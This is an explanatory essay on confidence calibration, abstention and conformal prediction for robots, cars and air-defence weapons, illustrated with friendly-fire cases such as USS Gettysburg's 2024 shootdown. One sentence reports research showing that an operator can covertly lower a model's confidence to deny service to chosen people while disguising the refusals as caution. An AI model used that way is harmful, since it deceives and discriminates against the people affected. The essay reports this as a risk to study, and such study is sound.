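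Results like that tend to get worse once attackers know about the defence. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting manipulated images and defeated all ten by designing images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. If the detector reads the same pixels as the classifier, an attacker has to manipulate only one source of data. Deceiving different kinds of sensor at once, such as a camera and a radar, is harder, because a projected image of a pedestrian reflects no radar waves and a wooden rocket launcher has no warm engine for a thermal camera to detect.

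## Confidence estimates a machine can act on

A novelty detector can flag an image as strange, but the threshold rule requires a probability. Most perception software attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each label or detection. A machine can use that number as the probability only if the number matches how often the software is right.

### Calibration

Engineers call this match calibration. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it for robots. Let *C* be the confidence a robot reports, and let *Y* be 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails. The robot is perfectly calibrated if

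P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c*.

In other words, it should complete 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence.

A detector can be accurate and still badly calibrated. Here is a hypothetical one that is right about 901 of 1,000 detections:

| Reported confidence | Detections | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| 90% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
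| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

Its accuracy is 90% and its average confidence is 95%. The most serious gap is in the top row, where it is wrong five times as often as its confidence implies. Suppose each detection is an aircraft identified as hostile, and a weapon fires when confidence is above 98% because a wrongful shot is 50 times as bad as a missed threat. The weapon would fire at all 800 aircraft in the top row. Its designers would expect 8 wrongful shots but get 40, which would be as bad as 2,000 missed threats. Holding fire on all 800 would miss only 760 threats.

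The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections in each row. Here it is 4.9 percentage points. It can be misleading for a weapon that fires only on top-row detections, because good calibration in the other rows can hide poor calibration in the top row.

Engineers usually correct overconfidence after training. They run the detector on labelled examples it hasn't seen and fit a formula that converts reported confidence into observed accuracy, so that 99% in the table becomes 95%. One such formula, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before computing probabilities. If the constant is 2, the raw scores of 5, 0 and 0 from the previous section give the top label 85.9% instead of 98.7%.

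Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured how well this works for two detectors that locate objects around a car. They also tested the detectors on corrupted data, such as images with simulated snow or excess brightness. The table gives the average calibration error with the best standard correction:

| | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, uncorrected | 8.6% | 15.5% |
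| Familiar data, corrected | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Corrupted data, uncorrected | 13.0% | 22.5% |
| Corrupted data, corrected | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The correction still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error was more than twice as large for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar.

Recalibration can't help with an object the detector missed, because a missed object has no confidence score (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, call this a major safety gap, since a car needs an estimate of how likely its path is to be clear. Their network estimates how densely objects occur at each point of the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of objects there, Λ, and the probability that the region is empty is *e*<sup>−Λ</sup>.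 If Λ for the car's path is 0.02, there is about a 2% chance that something is in the way. That is above the 1% braking threshold from the earlier example, so the car would brake even if the detector had reported nothing.

Zollo and Zemel studied four robot models that turn images directly into movements. They tested whether the average probability a model gave its chosen movements predicted success in simulated household tasks. In the models they followed through whole tasks, calibration was best around the middle of the task and then often got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete its task may still give its next movement a high probability. A gate that relied on this score could therefore let the robot carry on after an irreversible failure.

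### Noise and ignorance

A detector's output may be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training data included too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty). A distant figure at dusk, for example, may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell whether it is a person or a post. A sharp picture of a person in a wheelchair may also produce an uncertain result if the training data included few wheelchairs. The ensembles described in the previous section can help distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

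More training data reduces ignorance but not noise. To reduce noise, *JUCAL* (2026) recommends measuring more about each case, for example by adding a thermal camera. This can increase ignorance at first, because the model has to learn what the new measurements mean.

The data also have to come from the right source. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the usual source removes the model's epistemic uncertainty, while a single observation from another source removes all of it. Similarly, another million miles of driving in Arizona would give a self-driving car little data about snow.

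The distinction between noise and ignorance affects what a machine should do next. A closer look can help with noise but seldom helps with ignorance, such as that of the classifier that mistook rakes for rifles.

### When to decline to answer

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain, or decline to answer, and analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of *c*. If the most likely label has probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the classifier should answer only if *p* is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if putting the wrong object in the bin is 20 times as bad as asking, a robot should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025)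 gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from abstaining.

The same reasoning extends the threshold rule to weapons that can refer the decision to a person. Suppose a wrongful shot is 50 times as bad as a missed threat, and a referral is a tenth as bad as a missed threat. If the person always decides correctly, the weapon should fire on its own only when the probability of a threat is above 99.8%, dismiss the threat when it is below 10%, and refer the decision in between. Without the option to refer, it should fire above 98%, so having that option raises the threshold for firing on its own.

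A higher threshold means fewer answers and usually fewer errors among them. For the detector in the first table, the trade-off is:

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Share of cases answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 92% | 7.0% |
| 70% | 97% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 9.9% |

Researchers compare abstaining systems by plotting these pairs as a curve. In a much-cited 2017 result, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv reached a 2% error rate on ImageNet by answering only 60% of cases, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's top five.

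*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with an ideal one, on which the system accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. Ideally, the detector in the table could answer 90.1% of cases without an error. Recalibration does little to close the gap between the actual and ideal curves, because it changes the confidence values but rarely their order. If 99% becomes 95%, the 40 errors in the top row are still mixed in with the 760 correct detections. Separating them takes a better score, such as one based on the network's internal features or the disagreement between several models.

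Recalibration still matters because it determines where on the curve the machine operates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. A weapon with a 98% threshold would fire 800 times using the detector's original confidence values, but would never fire after recalibration.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, offers a guarantee even if the model's probabilities are wrong. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and works as follows:

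1. Collect *n* examples with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose the tolerable failure rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new case, keep every answer whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

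If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, the resulting set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is because the new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions among the examples' scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the score in position *k* is at least *k*/(*n* + 1).

With 20 examples and a tolerable failure rate of 10%, the formula gives position 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The guarantee is 19/21, or 90.5%. Using *n* instead of *n* + 1 would give position 18 and a guarantee of only 85.7%.

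Suppose the score in position 19 is 0.72, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.28. A person tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.36 and everything else 0.09. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl and the model had given it 0.94, the robot would have kept only that option and acted on it.

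### KnowNo and its successors

The bowl example comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this method for robots that plan with a language model and called it KnowNo. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". If conformal prediction leaves exactly one option, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

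In one test, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85% correct plans. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options to the set until their total probability passes a fixed level:

| | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

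In experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods it was compared with. With GPT-3.5, a weaker planner for this purpose, it still chose the correct plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the robot asks for help more often.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by its worst step, so the 85% guarantee covers the whole sequence. If each step had a separate 85% guarantee, three independent steps would all succeed only 61% of the time.

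The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, which explains most of the gap between 87% and 76%. It also holds only if the text description given to the language model is correct. If the camera software labels a metal bowl as plastic, the robot may be left with only one option and put metal in the microwave without asking. KnowNo therefore protects against ambiguous instructions much better than against misperception.

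Later work has tried to reduce requests for help and to cover more kinds of failure. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check on whether each step is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, which reduces requests for help. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) adapts the score to the situation and applies the method to both planning and object detection, which is closer to the problem of misperception.

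*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) covers robots that can identify the right action but can't perform it. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks a person. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over and the robot learns from the correction. In a task with cups, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene.

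Calibrated questions also raised success with ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, but the difference was only three trials in 20. The guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what the movements would do, so an error in the predicted result can still go undetected.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose a car's answer sets contain the truth in 95% of 900 daytime cases and 45% of 100 night cases. That makes 900 of 1,000, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the sets miss the truth in more than half of the night cases. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night if they have enough examples of each, but they can't do this for every possible scene. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showed that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input unless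 its answer sets are too large to be useful.

The average also combines cases where the robot acts alone with cases where it asks for help. In the kitchen test, KnowNo acted alone 33% of the time and failed to reach the correct plan 13% of the time. If all those failures happened when it acted alone, 39% of its unaided plans were wrong. Irreversible actions need a limit on the error rate among unaided actions, which the standard guarantee doesn't provide.

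Coverage also depends on luck in choosing the examples. Yuan and colleagues used 80 examples and a target of 85%. About one such set in 20 would give a true coverage below roughly 78%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and tightened the threshold to allow for bad luck. By calculation, they had to aim for about 89% coverage to be 99% sure of getting at least 85%.

A more serious limit is that new cases must resemble the examples. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies in which researchers set detection thresholds on familiar data and then tested them in changed conditions. In both studies, the thresholds could not guarantee a miss rate in the changed conditions. In fog, recalibration improved the confidence values, but the detector still became worse at locating objects. Recalibrating for a new place normally takes labelled examples from that place, as *Generalization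 Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, and a machine that has just arrived has none.

An adversary can violate the assumption deliberately. If 5% of possible decoys fool a detector, an attacker who learns which ones they are can use only those, raising the failure rate from 5% to 100%. Operators can also abuse abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its overall performance high, and so deny service to particular people while making the refusals look like caution.

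### Adapting to change

Several methods relax the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to reweight the examples to match new conditions. If fog makes up 2% of the examples but 40% of today's driving, each foggy example gets a weight of 20 and each clear one a weight of about 0.6. This works only if engineers can estimate those shares, the examples include some fog, and the correct answer for a given image hasn't changed.

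Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that adjusts the failure rate used in step 3 after every case:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss. Over a long enough run the share of misses approaches the target, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

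But the method requires the machine to find out what actually happened after each prediction. A car can easily do this when it predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Anushri Dixit and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to robots moving among other moving agents. A missile battery, however, often can't find out whether the aircraft it shot down was about to attack. The method also corrects itself only after mistakes, which is tolerable if a robot takes a slightly wrong path but not if someone dies.

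Beemelmanns and colleagues instead adjust the detector's confidence according to how familiar an object's features are. On corrupted data, this reduced the calibration error only from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera and from 7.1% to 6.9% for the lidar. The error fell more, from 5.1% to 3.6%, when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The method relies on unfamiliar objects having unfamiliar features, but as the previous section explained, their features are often familiar.

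### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

All these methods estimate failure rates from examples, so the number of examples limits how low a failure rate testers can demonstrate. If a machine fails each independent trial with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls below 5% after about 3/*p* trials, so testers need about that many trials, all without a failure, to rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence.

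| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Completing 3,000 trials without a failure shows only that a machine's failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Even a machine with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half that limit, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

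Trials also provide full evidence only if they are independent and resemble real use. If testers film 30 scenes and vary each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Even with no failures, that would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. A software update can change how the machine fails, so testers arguably need to restart the count after each one.

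Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. Large fleets can eventually collect that much evidence because people drive all the time.

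Weapons fire far less often, and nobody can stage millions of realistic encounters with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that Patriot batteries in the Iraq war had potentially observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two friendly jets that the batteries shot down in 2003 would be one error in a million. Showing beforehand that the error rate was lower than that would have taken three million trials without a failure, so the batteries could have passed any practical test and still shot down both jets.

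These limits apply to confidence values as well. Supporting a firing threshold of 98% takes at least 149 error-free test cases in which the system reported that confidence, which is feasible. The 99.8% threshold in the example where a person is available to ask takes about 1,500. A reported confidence of 99.9999% is extrapolation, whatever formula produced it, and engineers should cap the value at what their tests can support. If the cap is below the firing threshold, the weapon shouldn't fire on that score alone.

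## Confirmation from independent sources

If the evidence from one sensor is too weak, a machine can check a second sensor. In the earlier radar example, a second flag raised the probability that a track was hostile from 32% to about 96%, and a third pushed it above the 98% required to fire. Flags from separate sensors of the same quality have the same effect if the sensors' errors are unrelated.

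### Common-cause failure

Errors in different sensors are often related. In a common-cause failure, a single event or fault makes several components fail together, although the design relies on them failing separately. For example, two radars may share a power supply or run the same faulty software. If two sensors share every fault, a detection by the second adds no evidence that the first is correct.

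Usually the sensors share only some of their faults. Suppose each sensor still flags 2% of harmless tracks, but some of these false alarms have a common cause, such as radio interference, that triggers all the sensors at once:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability after two flags | Probability after three flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 93.9% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 81% |
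| 50% | 47% | 46% |

Even if only one false alarm in 100 has a common cause, flags from three sensors leave the probability that the detection is correct just below the firing threshold. A fourth sensor doesn't raise it, because nearly all the remaining false alarms have a common cause, and more sensors of the same kind can't remove those. Nuclear engineers estimate the share of failures with a common cause for backup pumps and generators, and call it the beta factor. Before adding a third sensor, a designer should find out what the existing two have in common.

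How a machine combines two sensors also matters. With independent errors, the simplest rules give:

| Rule | Harmless tracks that trigger action | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 5% |
| Act only if both sensors flag | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Act if either sensor flags | 3.96% | 0.25% |

Requiring two sources to agree suits a weapon, because a wrongful shot is worse than a missed target, while a car's brakes should respond to either source, because missing an obstacle is worse than braking unnecessarily. Combining the evidence into one probability is better than counting how many sources agree, because the same estimate can be used with different thresholds, such as 1% for braking and 98% for firing.

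### Cameras, radar and lidar

Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors. Self-driving cars typically use three kinds of sensor with different weaknesses. Cameras show colour and texture, which helps tell a pedestrian from a post, but glare and darkness impair them. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog and at night, but it gives only a rough outline. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely, though heavy rain, snow and fog scatter its light.

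The software can merge the raw data before it looks for objects, or let each sensor produce its own list of objects and then compare the lists. Merging early can reveal an object that is too faint for any one sensor to detect. Comparing lists makes it easier to see which sensor is wrong, but the software has to match the entries correctly. If a radar's bearing is off by 2 degrees, an echo from a pedestrian 45 metres away appears about 1.6 metres to one side, and the software might match it to a parked car there.

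A fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 illustrates the risk of requiring confirmation before braking. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla said that Autopilot had not detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar filtered out anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. That September, Tesla announced software that could brake on radar evidence without confirmation from the camera.

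Tesla later took the opposite course and began removing radar from new cars in 2021. Musk argued that when radar and vision disagree, the software has to choose between them, and that vision is much more precise. His argument has some force if the radar is poor. A sensor that flags 40% of harmless objects and 60% of dangerous ones raises the odds that a flagged object is dangerous by only half, and software that gives it the same weight as vision will brake needlessly. But the software can use both sensors and weight each by its record in the current conditions, because radar may help much more in fog than at noon.

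Different types of sensors can still fail together. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and an error in a shared clock misaligns data from cameras, lidar and radar. Redundant sensors also don't protect against a fault in the software that combines their data. In Tempe, the radar and lidar on Uber's car both detected the woman the car hit more than five seconds before impact, but their readings went to the same faulty tracking software.

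### IFF and other checks in air defence

Air defence crews rely heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship, battery or aircraft sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified sends a coded reply. Civil transponders reply with a four-digit code and the aircraft's altitude. The current US and NATO military version, Mode 5, encrypts both query and reply, so only an aircraft with the right equipment and current keys can answer.

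A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is off, damaged or loaded with an expired key, or because its own wing blocks the antenna. The equipment that sends the query or displays the reply may also be faulty. Airliners don't carry Mode 5 at all, so silence is no help in telling an airliner from a bomber.

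The value of silence depends on how often friendly aircraft are silent. Suppose that one in ten approaching aircraft is hostile, that the rest are friendly, and that hostile ones never produce a valid reply:

| Friendly aircraft whose replies fail to appear | Probability that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

If the system is completely broken, the lack of a reply provides no information, and the probability stays at the original 10%. Repeating the query doesn't help, because whatever blocked the first reply will probably block the next.

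Crews have several other sources of information about an aircraft. Over Link 16, a military data network, friendly aircraft automatically broadcast their identity and position. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. A flight schedule shows who should be in the air, and return corridors set the route, height and speed for friendly aircraft. Passive receivers can identify the type of radar an aircraft carries, and a pilot may be able to fly close enough to look at it.

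Networks can also make one judgement look like several. If one ship labels a track hostile and Link 16 displays that label on five other ships, the crews of those five ships have not confirmed it.

### USS Gettysburg

On 21 December 2024, the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts launched their first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air and missile defence, but TWZ reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

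The cruiser's crew knew little about the night's plan. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a close reading of the Navy's redacted investigation, Shukla (2026) notes that they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides omitted the plan for defensive fighter patrols and the ranges for handing over targets between fighters and ships.

The ship's identification equipment was also failing. The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the preceding week. In the last five hours, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed five times. The strike group's standing orders required working IFF, but the crew reset the system each time without reporting the failures to the group. Air Force Times reports that the Link 16 data link was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT.

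Several more problems coincided shortly before 11:30 p.m. GMT. A new watch was taking over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs its weapons. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar plane overhead had a faulty radar. IFF was malfunctioning again, and the people on watch didn't know it.

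Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two Super Hornets were still returning. The ship's system listed the jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Within about two minutes of detecting them, Gettysburg fired at the leading jet, and about 40 seconds later it fired at the other. The leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile missed by about 100 feet. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

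The figures in the previous table give a rough idea of how much the crew's mistaken trust in their equipment could have mattered. Suppose that one in ten unidentified tracks approaching the ship was a missile. A crew that believed IFF was working would take silence to mean an 85% chance of a missile. If they also believed Link 16 was working equally well, the absence of a position report would raise their estimate to 99.6%. With both systems broken, the true probability would still be 10%.

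Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described a possible common cause in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The account dates from early 2025, before the Navy published its findings, and relies on unnamed informants. According to Eyer, one program in the Aegis system handled Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of radar emissions, and it sometimes delayed all three. One operator had recognised the jet from its radar and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the system. CEC, which might have identified the jet independently, was down.

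Eyer also writes that Aegis automatically queries a target before launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. On this account, the block relied on the software that was losing the replies, so when a reply went missing, the ship could fire as if the target had never sent one. Eyer writes that during the attack the ships had orders to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly", which resembles the weapons free order described earlier. With unreliable IFF, such an order puts every returning jet at risk.

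The published findings partly support this account. They confirm that IFF sometimes failed to display Mode 5 replies or match them with CEC tracks, and Navy officials attributed the IFF problem to software that affected other ships too. But Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators as citing "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly.

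The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Faulty equipment explains why some evidence was missing, but not why nobody confirmed the aircraft's identity by voice. According to Eyer, someone on the carrier announced on the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as contributing factors.

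The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, including the IFF software, and has started 15 training initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units. Because the Navy redacted many of the conclusions, outsiders can't tell how well the changes address that night's faults.

### The Black Hawks

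On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Unlike the USS Gettysburg, the fighters were not under attack, and they had about eight minutes between first detecting the helicopters and firing. The pilots had several ways to check the helicopters' identity and the support of an AWACS plane, which carries a large radar and a crew of controllers.

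| Check | Black Hawks, 1994 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | The helicopters used the wrong code for that area, and an encrypted reply appeared only briefly | Replies did not appear reliably, and the watch did not know |
| Shared air picture | AWACS controllers had tracked the helicopters but did not warn the fighters | Link 16 position reports were unreliable |
| Flight schedule | The fighter pilots did not know that the helicopters were there | The crew believed that all the jets had landed |
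| Voice radio | The helicopters and fighters used different frequencies | A warning from the carrier had no effect |
| Another look | The pilots flew past and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24s | Radar coverage was limited until shortly before firing |

Several of the 1994 failures resulted from how the American forces were organised. The Army helicopters operated largely outside the Air Force's planning, so their crews did not receive the right code or radio settings, and the fighter pilots did not receive the helicopters' flight times. Scott Snook, a former Army officer who studied the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000), showed how units had gradually replaced the official procedures with local habits. Each habit made sense within its unit, but together they removed the coordination that other units relied on.

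The visual check was not fully independent either. The electronic checks had already suggested that the helicopters were not friendly when the pilots flew past them at high speed. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Mi-24s. The leader identified them as Mi-24s, and when the wingman reported seeing two helicopters, the leader took this as agreement.

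A second look can add little evidence when the observer already expects a particular answer. Suppose a pilot correctly recognises 90% of Mi-24s but, after seeing no IFF reply, also calls 45% of Black Hawks Mi-24s. The pilot's report of an Mi-24 then only doubles the odds that the helicopter is hostile. The visual check would be more useful if the wingman had to name the type before hearing the leader's opinion.

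### The shootdowns of 2026

During the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It said the incident happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

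Early reports disagreed about what shot down the three US F-15Es. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said it was generally believed that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible. But according to TWZ, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a similar account from Air & Space Forces Magazine and notes that the US military had not publicly confirmed it. Neither government appears to have published its investigators' findings since.

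New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets had failed to reply to IFF, or whether the fault was at the receiving end. If each transponder independently failed 2% of the time, all three would fail together about 8 times in a million. A shared cause is far more plausible, such as a fault in the shooter's equipment, a wrong key loaded into all three jets, or a decision to fire without a proper check. The public evidence doesn't show which it was.

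Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command gave its first public explanation two days later, a preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) says the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches at ships and American forces. The pilot is in good condition, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. A full investigation is under way.

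### Which checks a computer could make

In the Black Hawk and Gettysburg cases, someone in the same force knew or could have found out that the aircraft were friendly, but the people who fired did not get that information or did not act on it. They also took the lack of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy. The 2026 cases may fit this pattern, but it is established only that they happened during or soon after real attacks. Accidents also show only when checks failed, not how many shootdowns the same checks have prevented.

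Computers could make several of these checks without any advance in AI:

- *Testing IFF on known friends.* A ship can regularly query aircraft that it has already identified by other means, such as its own helicopter. If IFF is working and each aircraft replies 98% of the time, the chance that three known friends in a row are silent is 8 in a million. Such a result would show that the system was faulty, even if it hadn't reported an error.
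- *Counting the jets.* A carrier knows how many aircraft it has launched and recovered. An automatic tally on Gettysburg's displays could have shown that some had not landed.
- *Remembering earlier replies.* Eyer writes that one operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. At 300 knots, a jet travels 5 nautical miles a minute. The software could compare each new track with the places a lost friendly aircraft could have reached.
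- *Comparing flight data.* Software could check height, speed and direction against both known missiles and the corridor for returning jets. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster than 300 knots and much lower than 2,000 feet in their final approach.

These checks also have weaknesses. If the software transferred a friendly label from a lost track to a new one nearby, it could label an incoming missile friendly, so an earlier friendly reply should only raise the probability that the new track is friendly. A tally sent over Link 16 is useless when Link 16 is down. Ideally, the checks would run on separate computers and use a separate radio link, because running them all in the Aegis software could create another common cause of failure.

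Software can warn a crew that a jet is friendly, but it can't replace experience working with the carrier. Shukla argues that the group needed tighter central control once its IFF and data links had known faults. The group was using "command by negation", under which Gettysburg could fire unless a superior intervened. This depends on superiors having accurate information and enough time to object.

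### Would an automatic block have helped?

A rule in Aegis that prevented Gettysburg from firing whenever IFF was faulty would probably have saved the Super Hornet, provided that Aegis recognised the fault. A system that checked only whether its own hardware was running might not detect replies stuck elsewhere in the software. Testing IFF on known friends would be more reliable.

But a complete block would have been dangerous. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, a US official told TWZ. If each of the eleven daily IFF faults had lasted ten minutes, the block would have prevented Gettysburg from firing for almost two hours a day, and for 50 minutes in the last five hours. An enemy who learned to jam IFF could also stop the ship from firing.

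The threshold rule shows why the crew could reasonably fear waiting. A wrongful shot at a Super Hornet might kill two people, while the missiles that hit USS Stark in 1987 killed 37. If these were the only harms, the ship should fire whenever the probability of a real attack exceeded 2/39 (about 5%). If its short-range weapons and the other escorts would stop four in five such attacks anyway, the threshold would rise to about 21%. The 10% probability from the earlier example lies between these thresholds, so the right decision would depend on details that a crew can't work out in a few seconds.

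Additional evidence would therefore help more than a fixed ban. The carrier's approach controllers were already in contact with the leading jet, so a call to them could have established its identity in seconds. The investigators found that people had enough time, which suggests that they could have waited for an answer.

A limited block seems more sensible. When IFF fails its test, the software could stop treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, show the fault to every operator and alert the rest of the group. It could also change the default from weapons free to weapons tight, so that the crew would need positive evidence of a threat, such as missile-like speed and height, before firing. A ship with working IFF could take over long-range shots. The captain would still need to be able to override the restriction if a missile were about to hit the ship, but the override would be safe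 only if the captain had better information than Gettysburg's captain had that night.

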